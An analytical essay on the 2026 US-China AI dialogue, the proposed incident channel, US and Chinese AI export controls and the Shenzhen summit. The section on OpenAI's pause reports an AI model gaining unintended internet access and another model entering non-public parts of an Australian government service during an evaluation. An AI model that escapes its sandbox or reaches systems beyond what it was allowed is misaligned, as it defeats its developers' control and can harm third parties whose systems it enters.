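Xi visited the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments did not issue a joint text. The American wording in the table comes from the White House fact sheet, as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). The Chinese wording comes from *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

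| Point | American text | Chinese text |
|---|---|---|
| Status | The two countries "established" the dialogue | The two sides "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Purpose | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
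| Incidents | A "bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | A "bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

The sentences are so similar that officials must have negotiated them together and then adjusted them. In both, the modest purpose is for the two sides to "exchange views", as they did in Geneva. Neither text specifies who is in charge, how often the two sides will meet or what subjects they will discuss.

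The most visible difference is the name for the technology. Trump dislikes the word "artificial" and had begun to say "super intelligence" instead, a term he also used at the UN that month. According to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026), the White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use the term. The Chinese text uses "AI" throughout and doesn't mention this agreement. Beijing apparently accepted the new term in American documents but kept "AI" in its own.

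The wording could matter for the incident channel, because a government that wanted to avoid reporting something could point to the difference between "superintelligence" and "AI". Researchers normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than any human at almost everything. An "SI incident" in that sense would be extremely rare, while an "AI incident" could be a chatbot's wrong medical advice. The White House plainly uses "SI" to mean the technology in general, so the two terms probably cover the same things in practice.

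The gap between the American "by November" and the Chinese "in November" is smaller, since a meeting in October would have fit only the American wording. Both texts refer to the "next" exchange, so both governments counted New York as the first.

In the last item on the Chinese list, which the AI coverage mostly passed over, the two militaries agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication and prevention "as soon as possible". The memorandum is separate from the AI channel, but the two would overlap in an incident involving a drone or ship controlled by an AI system. The officers on the spot would presumably use the military line, and whoever runs the AI channel might hear about it later.

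The presidents' remarks differed more than the texts did. Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity, while Xi said it must develop under human control (ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026)). Trump also said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. Officials in Beijing were calling the dialogue an "important pathway" by 28 September, according to Anadolu Agency's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

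### Bessent's programme and Kratsios's limits

Bessent gave the fullest account of the dialogue on 10 November, at a dinner in New York for the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations. He expected the two governments to compare how they check powerful models before launch and how they keep "human judgment firmly in command". They would also set up a direct channel for promptly alerting each other to serious incidents involving their models, according to Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026). He warned against "illusions about the differences" between the two countries (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)).

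The phrase on human judgment goes further than what Biden and Xi agreed in Lima, which covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, but it is also much vaguer. Read literally, it would apply to a bank that lets a model approve loans, which Bessent surely did not mean. The phrase only expresses an attitude until the two sides list the decisions that a person has to make.

Testing is the most practical of the three subjects, but it is particularly difficult for the American side because, in July, the administration was still negotiating with American companies over voluntary safety standards for new models. Its officials could describe good testing to Beijing, but they could not promise that American laboratories would do it, and Beijing would have good reason to ask whether they would.

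All of this comes from the American description. The Chinese list from September includes the incident channel but not testing or human judgment. *U.S. officials, experts urge continued efforts toward steady, constructive relations with China* (Shi and Liu, 2026), Xinhua's account of the dinner, changed Bessent's "superintelligence" to "artificial intelligence". It kept his remark about guarding against shared risks and misunderstandings but left out all three subjects. This does not prove that Beijing objected to them. More likely, it had not yet decided and saw no reason to let an American speech set the agenda.

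Michael Kratsios had also set limits on dialogue soon after the summit. He wrote on X that the United States was committed to dialogue but that it could not be allowed to "drift toward global governance". He added that Washington rejected any "globalist scheme of control" for the technology, according to Stan. He had told the UN much the same a year earlier. This limit would still allow alerts and an exchange of testing methods in the talks with China, but it would make it hard to create a common standard that binds American companies or to ask an outside body to judge whether a government had failed to report something.

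Beijing's limit concerns development. Guo's statements always link the risks of AI to its development, which China understands to include access to technology. The dialogue's published purpose, to discuss "risks and benefits", is compatible with both governments' interpretations.

### What the channel does not yet define

On 3 October, a week after the two leaders agreed to the channel, Axios reported that the United States would propose an emergency notification system (Brown, 2026, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China*). The leaders had approved the idea, but officials still had to design the system.

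Nobody has said publicly what counts as an incident. The proposal in New York referred to national security events, the September texts only to "incidents", and Bessent's speech to "serious" ones. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) noted at once that it was unclear which incidents would qualify or what each side would tell the other. A high threshold would reserve the channel for emergencies, but AI incidents can look minor at first, and a government that waited until it was certain could warn the other too late. With a low threshold, each side would regularly report its laboratories' mistakes to its rival.

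EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found nothing in the public statements about who would staff the channel or what should happen after an alert. Treasury officials led the negotiation, but a warning about a spreading cyberattack needs to reach someone who understands networks and is available at any hour. In China, the recipient could be the foreign ministry, the internet regulator, the security services or MOFCOM. If it were MOFCOM, the ministry that argues with Washington about chips would also receive the first warnings about failures of American models.

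Bessent's wording puts the duty on the country whose model is involved. That works for an accident inside a laboratory, but less well if a gang in a third country downloads a Chinese model and uses it to attack an American port. The Chinese government may know nothing about the attack, and the Americans would notice it first. A useful channel would also let the victim ask the other country whether its model was involved, but none of the published descriptions mentions such questions.

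The greatest danger is that one side mistakes an accident for an attack. According to EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists that the two countries lack common criteria for when to notify each other and a common understanding of how to respond. Without them, a warning might make things worse. An official told that an American model is loose on the internet would have to decide whether the message is a real warning, an excuse prepared in advance, or cover for an operation.

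### OpenAI's pause as a test case

On 20 September, the day Bessent put the alert proposal to He Lifeng, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models because of an incident. It did not resume until 1 October, and Xi's visit to Washington began and ended during the pause. OpenAI explained in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that a research model had gained limited access to the internet. The company has since cut its frontier training off from the live internet.

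No channel existed yet, so nobody broke a promise. But suppose it had been running, on the terms published since.

The first question would have been whether the incident met the threshold, and an American official could have defended either answer. A model had gained access its developers had not intended, so this was an "SI incident" in the ordinary sense of the words. Whether it was "serious" depends on what the model could have done with the access, which OpenAI might not have known on the first day. It probably would not have qualified as a national security event, because the access was limited.

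The channel's published terms give no role to private companies such as OpenAI. The company would have had to inform a US agency, which would have had to pass the information to whoever runs the channel. If OpenAI had investigated for four days before telling the US government, the Chinese government could not have heard through the channel before the fifth day.

Deciding what to include in the message would be harder still. Chinese officials could do almost nothing with a short statement that a model had briefly reached the internet and that its developer had contained it. A more helpful message would describe how the model got out, which sites it reached and what it could do, so that Chinese engineers could look for traces on their own networks. But it would also reveal how strong an unreleased American model was, and perhaps a security flaw that OpenAI had not yet fixed. Even the news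 that a leading American laboratory had stopped its most important work for eleven days would be valuable to a competitor, and it would have arrived in the week of the summit.

The terms also do not specify what happens after a warning. Beijing might ask for more details, block traffic from OpenAI's addresses or only acknowledge the message. It could not check that the incident was over. If a Chinese ministry found an intruder in its computers a week later, it would have to decide whether the warning had been honest.

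I can only guess, but the company and the government both seem to have had reason to stay silent, because the access was limited, the details were sensitive and neither was obliged to speak.

That might have been the right decision for an event that harmed nobody in China. But it means the other side never learns from near misses, which are how airlines learned much of what they know about preventing crashes. The regular dialogue may suit such cases better than an emergency line, because engineers could discuss an incident there months later.

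Another OpenAI incident is a stronger argument for the channel. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of the company's models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. Australia is an American ally, but if the same model had entered a Chinese ministry's system, Chinese investigators would have seen an intrusion from an American company's computers, and espionage would have been the obvious explanation. A quick message through the channel might not have convinced them, but it would have given them another explanation to check.

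### Earlier hotlines between Washington and Beijing

The hotlines between the United States and China are a discouraging precedent for the new channel, and a closer one than the Cold War "red telephone" to which some commentators compared it.

A direct line between the American and Chinese presidents opened in 1998. In May 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. President Jiang Zemin did not take a call from Bill Clinton for about a week. In April 2001 an American surveillance plane collided with a Chinese fighter and made an emergency landing on the Chinese island of Hainan. American diplomats spent hours trying to reach a Chinese official who would talk to them.

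The two defence ministries agreed on a secure telephone link in 2008. On 4 February 2023, just after an American jet shot down the Chinese balloon, the Pentagon asked for a call between Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and his Chinese counterpart, Wei Fenghe. Beijing declined. China's defence ministry later said that the American use of force had not created the right atmosphere for a conversation. The line was working, but officials normally arrange such calls in advance, so Beijing could refuse before a call was placed.

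American officials usually give two reasons for this record. The first is that Chinese officers and diplomats cannot say much until the party leadership has settled its position, which takes longer than a crisis allows. The second is that Beijing blames most incidents on American patrols near its coast, so it does not want to make those patrols safer. Refusing a call is also a way for Beijing to show anger, as when it broke off military contacts over Pelosi's visit to Taiwan.

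Neither reason applies fully to AI. In the earlier cases, the Americans called to explain or discuss something that Beijing resented. An AI alert would give Chinese officials information they could use to protect their own networks, so they would have good reason to answer. The channel is more likely to fail on the sender's side, because sending an alert means admitting a failure that the other side may never discover.

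That can go wrong, as it did after the Chernobyl reactor exploded in April 1986. The Soviet government announced nothing for two days, until detectors at a Swedish power station had picked up the radiation. Within five months, governments had adopted a convention requiring countries to report such accidents. An AI model that copies itself onto foreign servers might not trigger any detector.

The 1963 hotline agreement between Washington and Moscow created a connection but left each government to decide when to use it. In 1971 they also agreed to notify each other immediately of any accidental or unauthorised incident involving a possible nuclear detonation that could create a risk of war. The American and Chinese governments have so far published the equivalent of the 1963 agreement, without saying where the line will run. An AI version of the 1971 agreement might begin with two events that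 engineers can recognise: a model running outside its developer's control, and a model breaking into the other country's critical infrastructure.

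## New controls in autumn 2026 and the Shenzhen summit

Three weeks after Xi left Washington, Beijing proposed its own export controls on AI. On 16 October 2026 China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) published a draft list of 23 AI technologies, including some used in models, agents and computing clusters. The list would restrict what Chinese AI companies can take abroad, unlike China's mineral controls, which limit what foreign factories can buy.

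AsiaOne reported that month that, under the draft, a Chinese laboratory would need permission to install a restricted model on servers in Brazil, for example, but not to let Brazilians use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The draft also exempts technology already published in papers or open-source releases and promises simpler licensing for open-source exports. Chinese laboratories give away many of their best models, so these exemptions probably cover most of the Chinese AI that foreigners use now. MOFCOM said that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one of its aims was to prevent misuse.

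There is no public record of a final list as of early December. Until one takes effect, companies must register exports of the technologies on the draft list in advance, according to the newsletter ChinaTalk. MOFCOM can still tighten, soften or shelve the list, which makes it useful in bargaining. In 2025 both governments found that controls that had barely started were the easiest to trade away.

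### What the American rule covers

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) released its own new controls on 16 November, the day Trump left for Asia. They deal with remote access, which means renting computing power on chips in another country's data centre without importing the chips. BIS had told companies in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power this way was not an export, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese laboratory barred from buying Nvidia's best chips could therefore legally rent them by the hour in Malaysia or Thailand, according to Stanciuc's *China warns US of countermeasures over AI chip curbs* (2026).

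The new rule restricts the rentals by regulating chip exports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any foreign data centre that the exporter knows will supply a large amount of computing power to a company headquartered in China, Macau or a country under an American arms embargo, such as Russia. The requirement also applies if the company's ultimate parent is headquartered in one of these places. BIS will judge applications case by case.

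The requirement still applies after delivery. If a Malaysian operator buys chips for local customers and a year later rents most of them to a Chinese laboratory, it needs a licence for the change of use. Morrison Foerster notes that the requirement applies even if the current holder of the chips took no part in the original purchase, and even if the chips have been built into a foreign-made machine.

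BIS exempted commercial recommender systems, such as the software that chooses the next video in an app, because it does not consider them the same threat. The chips must run only these systems, and the data centre must report on their use, according to EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026). This will be hard to police, because a cluster that ranks videos could train a language model at other times.

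Separately, exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even if no Chinese company is involved. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if they file monthly reports, according to *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026). The exemption covers only the five-country requirement, so an American cloud company can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence but needs one if it plans to rent a large share of the chips to a Chinese laboratory.

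The rule also makes it harder for chip factories to show that a customer's design is not a restricted AI chip. It formally cancels the Biden-era rule on chip exports that BIS had stopped defending in May 2025. That earlier rule included an unenforced control on exporting the weights of AI models. Beijing had proposed a control on models a month before the cancellation.

BIS justified the rule by saying that Chinese companies might use rented chips for purposes including better weapons of mass destruction, cyber-espionage, disinformation and "algorithmic theft". Some of these are also subjects for the AI dialogue. Bessent had described the danger there as criminals and terrorists getting hold of powerful models, whereas BIS described it in the rule as coming from China.

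### How many chips the threshold allows

A "significant" amount of computing power is anything above 12,000,000 TPP in total, on the same measure that BIS uses for single chips. Nvidia's H200 performs 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. So:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 = 757.96.

A data centre can therefore provide Chinese companies with up to 757 H200s without crossing the threshold. Nvidia usually sells the chips in servers of eight, so the limit is 94 full servers. Crossing the threshold would take 2,404 of the older A100s, but only about 330 of the newer B200s.

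DeepSeek reported that training V3, its main model of December 2024, took 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800, which has about the same processing speed as the H200. The same job would take about five months on 757 H200s. A Chinese company just under the threshold could therefore train a model comparable to a good one from two years ago, or run a finished model for many customers, but it could not train a leading model of 2026 in a reasonable time.

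The threshold also counts data centres together if they are linked to share work as a single system. Three unconnected sites with 700 chips each would stay below it. The operator could still use them separately to answer users' questions, but would have to link them to train one large model across all three. The rule should therefore obstruct training much more than everyday use. The research firm SemiAnalysis expects some Chinese laboratories to respond by training at home and running their finished models abroad, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If those models are on MOFCOM's final list, the laboratories may need Chinese permission to install them abroad.

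The parts of the rule take effect at different times, and the truce runs out in the middle.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 November 2026 | Both licence requirements take effect |
| 21 December 2026 | Last day to complete qualifying shipments that were already on their way |
| 10 January 2027 | The trade truce expires unless the governments extend it |
| 19 January 2027 | Public comments close |
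| 17 February 2027 | Data centres that already rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies must have a licence |

The rule will affect existing Chinese customers most on the last of these dates, more than five weeks after the truce is due to expire. Until then the two governments can still bargain over it, and BIS can be generous or strict with licences without changing the rule's text. By SemiAnalysis's count, companies had already delayed or cancelled $12.58 billion of cloud business by early December.

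### Why the rule came three days before a summit

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) said in *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) that the rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations as saying, "I have never seen a BIS rule that was not written by BIS."

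In 2023 and 2024, the officials who talked to Beijing about financial stability or AI could say that another department wrote the chip rules. By November 2026, Bessent's Treasury was negotiating the truce and leading the AI dialogue, and it had also written the newest control. The talks in New York had already failed the test of separate institutions, and the new rule moved the dialogue further from passing it.

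The timing seems to have had more to do with Washington than Beijing. Huang had resigned from Nvidia the week before, after scrutiny of his ties to a former executive of Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company under investigation over chips sent to China. Bessent then said publicly that the Commerce Department had been late to restrict Nvidia's sales to Megaspeed. The House had already passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access. On 12 November, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that the rule could help the department answer its critics.

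Trump suggested another reason for the earlier delay, saying that Lutnick might have held back the restrictions on Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with China and that he himself understood "both sides of it", according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026). If he was right, diplomacy had held up an export control, which is what Republicans in Congress had feared when Raimondo set up her working groups. But Trump was only speculating. The Commerce and Justice departments said the same day that they had been investigating Megaspeed since 2024, and described the steps they had taken.

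Beijing can't have been surprised by the rule's content. In August, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* said that the administration might share a draft with industry as soon as September. Xi agreed to the AI dialogue and the incident channel after the press had reported that the rule was coming.

### Beijing's reply of 17 November

MOFCOM responded the next day, saying that Washington had stretched the idea of national security, abused export controls and interfered in normal business between Chinese and foreign companies. According to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026), the ministry also said that the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state". It asked Washington to return to settling differences through consultation and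 promised countermeasures if the United States "insist[s] on going its own way".

The foreign ministry was harsher. Its spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said it ran counter to the two sides' common understandings, according to Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026). "Long-arm jurisdiction" is Beijing's usual term for American rules that apply to dealings between other countries. The term fairly describes a rule that can require a Malaysian company to get an American licence before serving a Chinese one. It would also describe China's rare earth rule of October 2025, which Beijing has suspended but not withdrawn.

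Neither ministry said which understanding Washington had broken. The published terms of the truce suspend particular measures, including the affiliates rule, but contain no promise to stop issuing chip controls. Greer had also said that chip controls were outside the September talks. Beijing may have meant the general commitment to stable relations that the leaders made in May, or a private assurance. The rule goes against the spirit of the truce but does not breach its published terms. Beijing made much the same complaint in 2025, when Washington issued the affiliates rule after the Madrid talks.

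The threat was conditional, and Washington met the condition two days later by letting the rule take effect. No public record of a specific Chinese countermeasure had appeared by 5 December, nineteen days after BIS released the rule. Beijing had recently responded faster, answering the chip rules of October 2023 and December 2024 and the affiliates rule of 2025 within ten days.

Beijing could also retaliate without announcing it, for example by approving fewer rare earth licences or admitting fewer American chips. Nvidia's halt to H200 shipments, announced on the day of the ministry's threat, might be such a case, but its cause is unknown.

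### What the leaders said in Shenzhen

The two presidents met for about an hour in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the American rule took effect, during the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. It was their third meeting of the year. Xi had greeted Trump at the airport, which he had never done for a foreign leader, according to Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

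Beijing's readout, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that both leaders raised AI. Xi said the two countries should coordinate more closely to guard against its security risks and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump called for more cooperation on farm products, energy and "super intelligence". Xinhua kept Trump's term, although nine days earlier it had changed Bessent's to "artificial intelligence". Neither the readout nor the report of Bessent's interview the next day includes the phrase "minimum guardrails", so they don't show whether Trump used it in the meeting.

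In 2024 American officials found their Chinese counterparts dismissive of runaway AI, so it is significant that Xi himself raised human control in Shenzhen. But he had used similar words in September, and the readout mentions no action on the issue. The only new joint step it mentions is an agreement to draw up an "action plan" for stable relations.

The American account came mostly from Bessent, who spoke to CNBC on 20 November. The table compares what he said, as reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), with the Chinese readout.

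| Subject | Bessent | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| Humans in military decisions | Both leaders agreed to it | Not mentioned |
| Human control of AI in general | Not mentioned | Xi called for it |
| American chip controls | The H200 remains the most advanced chip China can buy, and the new rule has "curtailed" remote access | Not mentioned |
| Trade | A "robust discussion", with no details | A call to address each other's concerns |

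The disputes over technology remained unresolved. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that rare earth shipments were still far below their level before the 2025 trade war, and that the Chinese readout did not mention rare earths, the truce or chips. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few H200 chips because China was trying to build its own supply, though he thought it was "many years behind". He presented the limits on chips as settled policy and gave no sign that Trump had offered to loosen them.

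Talks on ordinary trade were making slow progress. The Board of Trade held its first meeting by video on 13 November, three days before the chip rule came out. MOFCOM, which had threatened countermeasures on 17 November, announced the meeting on the 19th and said that a working group on agriculture would meet soon. The board had not settled any tariff cuts, and the officials left those and the future of the truce for a fourth meeting between Trump and Xi, which they expected in Miami in mid-December.

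### The agreement on humans in military decisions

Bessent described the agreement on military decisions as one of the main achievements of Trump's trip. He said humans should always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and AI should not be autonomous in "major military actions".

These are very different commitments. Many warships carry guns that can detect and fire at an incoming missile automatically, because a sailor would take too long to decide. A ban on all automatic decisions would require navies to switch that mode off. A ban covering only major actions, such as starting a bombing campaign, would probably still allow it, along with a drone that picks out one vehicle. Generals do not leave major actions to software now, so the narrower ban would change little. Bessent's later remark that no "major military operation" should begin without a human being involved fits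 the narrower version better.

"Involved" is also vague, since an officer who launches a swarm of drones in the morning has been involved in everything they hit that afternoon. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, revised in 2023, requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", a standard that has never ruled out weapons that choose their own targets.

Beijing has not confirmed the agreement in any known text. Xi's sentence on human control is compatible with the agreement but concerns AI in general and does not mention armed forces. The Lima statement of 2024 covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments published it in almost the same words, so each could later hold the other to it. If Chinese forces ignored the Shenzhen understanding, Washington could cite only a television interview with its own Treasury secretary as evidence that China had agreed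 to it.

Bessent may well have reported the conversation accurately. China has said for years that humans should control powerful weapons, and the leaders could have agreed on the principle without negotiating a text. But if they did, the promise probably took little bargaining, whereas Biden's officials spent more than a year on one sentence about nuclear weapons.

Bessent also said that competition over AI would not affect the agreement. In the same interview, he said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. This is the simplest form of separation, in which the two governments agree on a rule for soldiers while competing over chips and models. Separation is easiest to maintain when the rule doesn't require either side to give up anything in the competition. A serious limit on autonomous weapons might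 require them to give up a good deal, because each military would worry that the other could react faster.

### The session promised for November

In September both governments had promised another round of the AI dialogue, which was due in November, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026).

No public record shows that the AI delegations met that month, and neither government has published a date, place, list of participants or readout. *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), published on 11 November by the Russian state news agency Sputnik, reports Bessent's statement that the two countries had launched a dialogue. This does not show that they held a new session, because both governments already counted the New York talks in September as the dialogue's first round.

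The delegations may have met privately, since staff-level talks are not always announced and officials preparing for Shenzhen must have been in contact. Either government could also count the presidents' conversation about AI as the promised exchange, because the American text did not specify who would take part. The session may instead have been delayed, as the second round was in 2024 after Sullivan and Wang Yi had agreed to it. A delay of a few weeks would mean little in a month when Bessent's department was also finishing a chip rule and preparing a summit. If there is still no session by spring, the delay will look more like the one in 2024.

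There is likewise no sign yet that the incident channel is working, or that officials have settled who would answer it.

### Did the talks survive?

The third test of separation is whether AI talks continue when a dispute breaks out over something else. In this case, the dispute was also about AI. The United States restricted China's access to computing power for AI, China threatened to retaliate, and two days later their presidents discussed the dangers of AI.

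Despite the new rule, neither president cancelled the meeting or dropped AI from the agenda, and Beijing did not publicly demand the rule's withdrawal as a condition for engaging on AI safety. The warning of "major setbacks" in the Chinese readout concerned Taiwan. This fits the pattern of 2024, when Beijing suspended nuclear arms talks over US arms sales to Taiwan but answered chip controls with trade measures.

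It is not yet clear whether the AI dialogue has survived the rule, because there is no record of a scheduled meeting between the AI delegations that was either held or cancelled. The summit is weak evidence. Presidents rarely cancel a summit three days beforehand, especially when one of them is hosting twenty other governments, and they can easily add a few sentences about AI. A meeting of engineers to compare their safety tests in the week after the rule would have been much stronger evidence.

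### Why Beijing kept talking

The simplest explanation is that Beijing now cares about AI risk. American models had become good enough at finding security flaws to threaten Chinese networks, and Xi raised the subject himself. A government worried about this would want to keep talking whatever happened to its chip supply. It would also want the delegations to meet soon and the incident channel to start, so the lack of any record for November counts somewhat against this explanation.

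Most analysts quoted in a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne thought that Beijing was playing for time. Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, said that Beijing regarded the American measures as "a natural part of the relationship" and had learned to keep its promises step by step instead of all at once. Kuo Yu-jen of National Sun Yat-sen University in Taiwan said that Xi's goal was "to keep dragging things out and keep talking". If they are right, AI is one of several subjects that keep the meetings going, and little can be concluded about AI from its survival as a topic. The slow delivery of rare earths and farm purchases fits this reading well.

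According to Xinhua, Trump also said that the United States does not support "Taiwan independence", a statement Xi may have wanted more than rented chips. Earlier administrations said the same, but Beijing presses every president to repeat it. Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group told Reuters that China had gained from the American position on Taiwan and from an easing of the technology embargo. The claim about easing is hard to reconcile with the tightening of the embargo that week, unless Wang meant the H200 licences.

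The rule may hurt Beijing less than its language suggests. Chinese planners want domestic companies to use Chinese chips, and the rule pushes them that way, as do Beijing's own limits on H200 imports. SemiAnalysis estimates that restricted Nvidia chips needing more than 1.5 gigawatts of power have already reached China. At about 1.5 kilowatts for each chip and its share of the cooling, that would be roughly a million chips, far more than earlier estimates of smuggling. If even half that many have arrived, the big laboratories have other ways to train their models, and the companies that relied on renting lose most.

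Beijing may instead be waiting. The truce expires on 10 January, and the deadline for existing data centres is in February. A countermeasure in November would have spoiled Xi's summit and used up a threat that might be more useful in Miami. MOFCOM could finalise China's draft controls on AI exports in a stricter form and present them as a response.

These explanations overlap, but they predict different things. If Beijing values the AI talks in their own right, the delegations should meet even if the truce collapses in January. If it mainly wants calm relations, the dialogue should fade once no summit is near. If it is saving its response for a better moment, the first sign will probably be a trade measure, and the AI talks may continue through it, as the Commerce and Treasury groups did in 2023. At present the last two explanations seem more likely than the first, mainly because Beijing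 has published so little about what it wants from the dialogue. Of those two, the desire for calm is less reassuring for anyone who hopes to use the incident channel, because a government that talks mainly to keep relations quiet has little reason to report an embarrassing accident.

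## The arguments over separating AI risk from export controls

American officials have told Beijing since 2023 that they will discuss the dangers of AI but not the chip controls. The scientists who met in Venice in 2024 wanted to shield safety research from the whole competition over AI. The reasoning behind both positions has four steps:

1. Some AI dangers would harm both countries.
2. Reducing them takes information that the other country holds.
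3. The two can share that information without helping each other build stronger AI.
4. So neither has to give anything up on chips to benefit from the talks.

Both Chinese and American writers accept that the two countries share some dangers from AI. Fudan University's *Xi-Trump Meeting Recalibrates China–U.S. AI Competition and Cooperation* (2026), by three research assistants at its AI governance centre, lists attacks on financial systems and critical infrastructure among these dangers. It says both countries have a national security interest in keeping terrorists and criminal networks from using AI for such attacks. But the dangers that each government sees in the other are not shared. If an American official's main fear is that China's armed forces will use AI, Beijing has no reason to help prevent that.

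*The Closing Window* (2026) argues that each government needs information from the other. It suggests that they tell each other where their major AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do, partly so that each can judge whether the other is close to building something catastrophic. Spies and satellites could supply some of this information, but probably not the results of laboratory tests.

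The conclusion about chips is weaker than it looks, because Beijing may still demand a concession even if one isn't necessary. An upstream country that loses nothing by sharing flood readings can still withhold them until its downstream neighbor lowers a steel tariff. The argument shows that separation would benefit both sides, but either can refuse it in the hope of getting more.

### Which safety work rivals can share

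Whether the two countries can share safety information without sharing capability is partly a technical question. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) considers whether each of four kinds of joint work could advance AI everywhere, help a rival catch up, expose other secrets or give the rival a chance to do harm.

| Joint work | Example | Main risk | Overall judgement |
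|---|---|---|---|
| Research on verification | A way to confirm how much computing power a training run used | A partner learns about hardware or builds in a back door | Less difficult |
| Shared protocols | A common definition of an AI incident | Governments bend the standard to suit their own companies | Less difficult |
| Shared infrastructure | A computing cluster for safety research | A partner uses it to build stronger AI | More difficult |
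| Evaluations | A test of whether a model can carry out cyberattacks | The test reveals secrets or ways to improve a model | More difficult |

Verification research and shared protocols are among the safer areas for cooperation, because verification only confirms what a developer already knows about its own system and protocols record what both sides know. The new incident channel lacks a common definition of an incident, which is the most obvious gap in the official dialogue and also among the safer ones to fill.

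Cooperating on evaluations is harder because testing for a model's most dangerous abilities requires methods that draw out its full capability. Researchers found, for example, that telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its answers on many tasks, and some developers have since built the instruction into their products. An American laboratory that explained how it uncovers a model's hacking skills might therefore help a Chinese laboratory improve those skills in its own model. Tests for false or biased answers carry much less of this risk, and Bucknall and colleagues suggest that rivals start with them.

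This complicates the programme Bessent described in November, because it includes comparing how the two countries check powerful models before launch. Officials could safely compare how long the checks take, who carries them out and what happens when a model fails, but they would have to be more careful about the test questions.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) is more optimistic. It cites Bucknall and colleagues in support of cooperation on verification and risk-management standards, but adds "risk evaluations", which they had put among the harder areas. It compares AI companies to Boeing and Airbus, which compete for orders but share safety information. The comparison fits accident reports better than safety methods, because some safety methods also improve the product. For example, training a model on people's ratings of its answers makes it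 safer and more useful, which helped make chatbots popular.

The assessment by Bucknall and colleagues is a reasoned judgement, since nobody has run an experiment on what rivals learn from each other's safety work. None of its 22 authors lists a Chinese institution as an affiliation, and a Chinese team might have ranked the risks differently. Bucknall and colleagues also distinguish research on verification from the inspections that would follow. Two teams can design a method for counting chips without learning anything secret, but an inspector who uses it in a data centre may notice what security equipment the owner has installed.

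China has been American researchers' most frequent foreign partner on AI safety papers since 2017, according to a count by Bucknall and colleagues. The claim that rivals can share safety information without sharing capabilities therefore seems right for definitions, research on verification methods and some tests. It fails for the tests that governments most want, which cover weapons and cyberattacks.

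### Do chip controls destroy trust?

Chinese scholars object that China will not believe warnings about AI from a country that is restricting its access to technology. The Fudan researchers call chips the most "readily verifiable test of both sides' sincerity" in the AI dialogue. Beijing can see whether a licence arrives, but not how worried American officials really are about runaway AI. The researchers add that even the licences cause suspicion, because the requirement to test H200 chips in the United States makes Chinese buyers fear tampering. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which uses Beijing's formula of "people-centered" AI, also discusses "technological blockades" and says that a growing trust deficit has politicised even the transparency of algorithms.

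One reply is that enemies often cooperate without trusting each other. In the early 1960s, the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for permissive action links, locks that prevent unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon. Americans were safer if Soviet warheads had locks, and Soviet engineers could study the design and decide for themselves whether it worked. The recipient of a method for testing AI models can likewise check it by trying it out.

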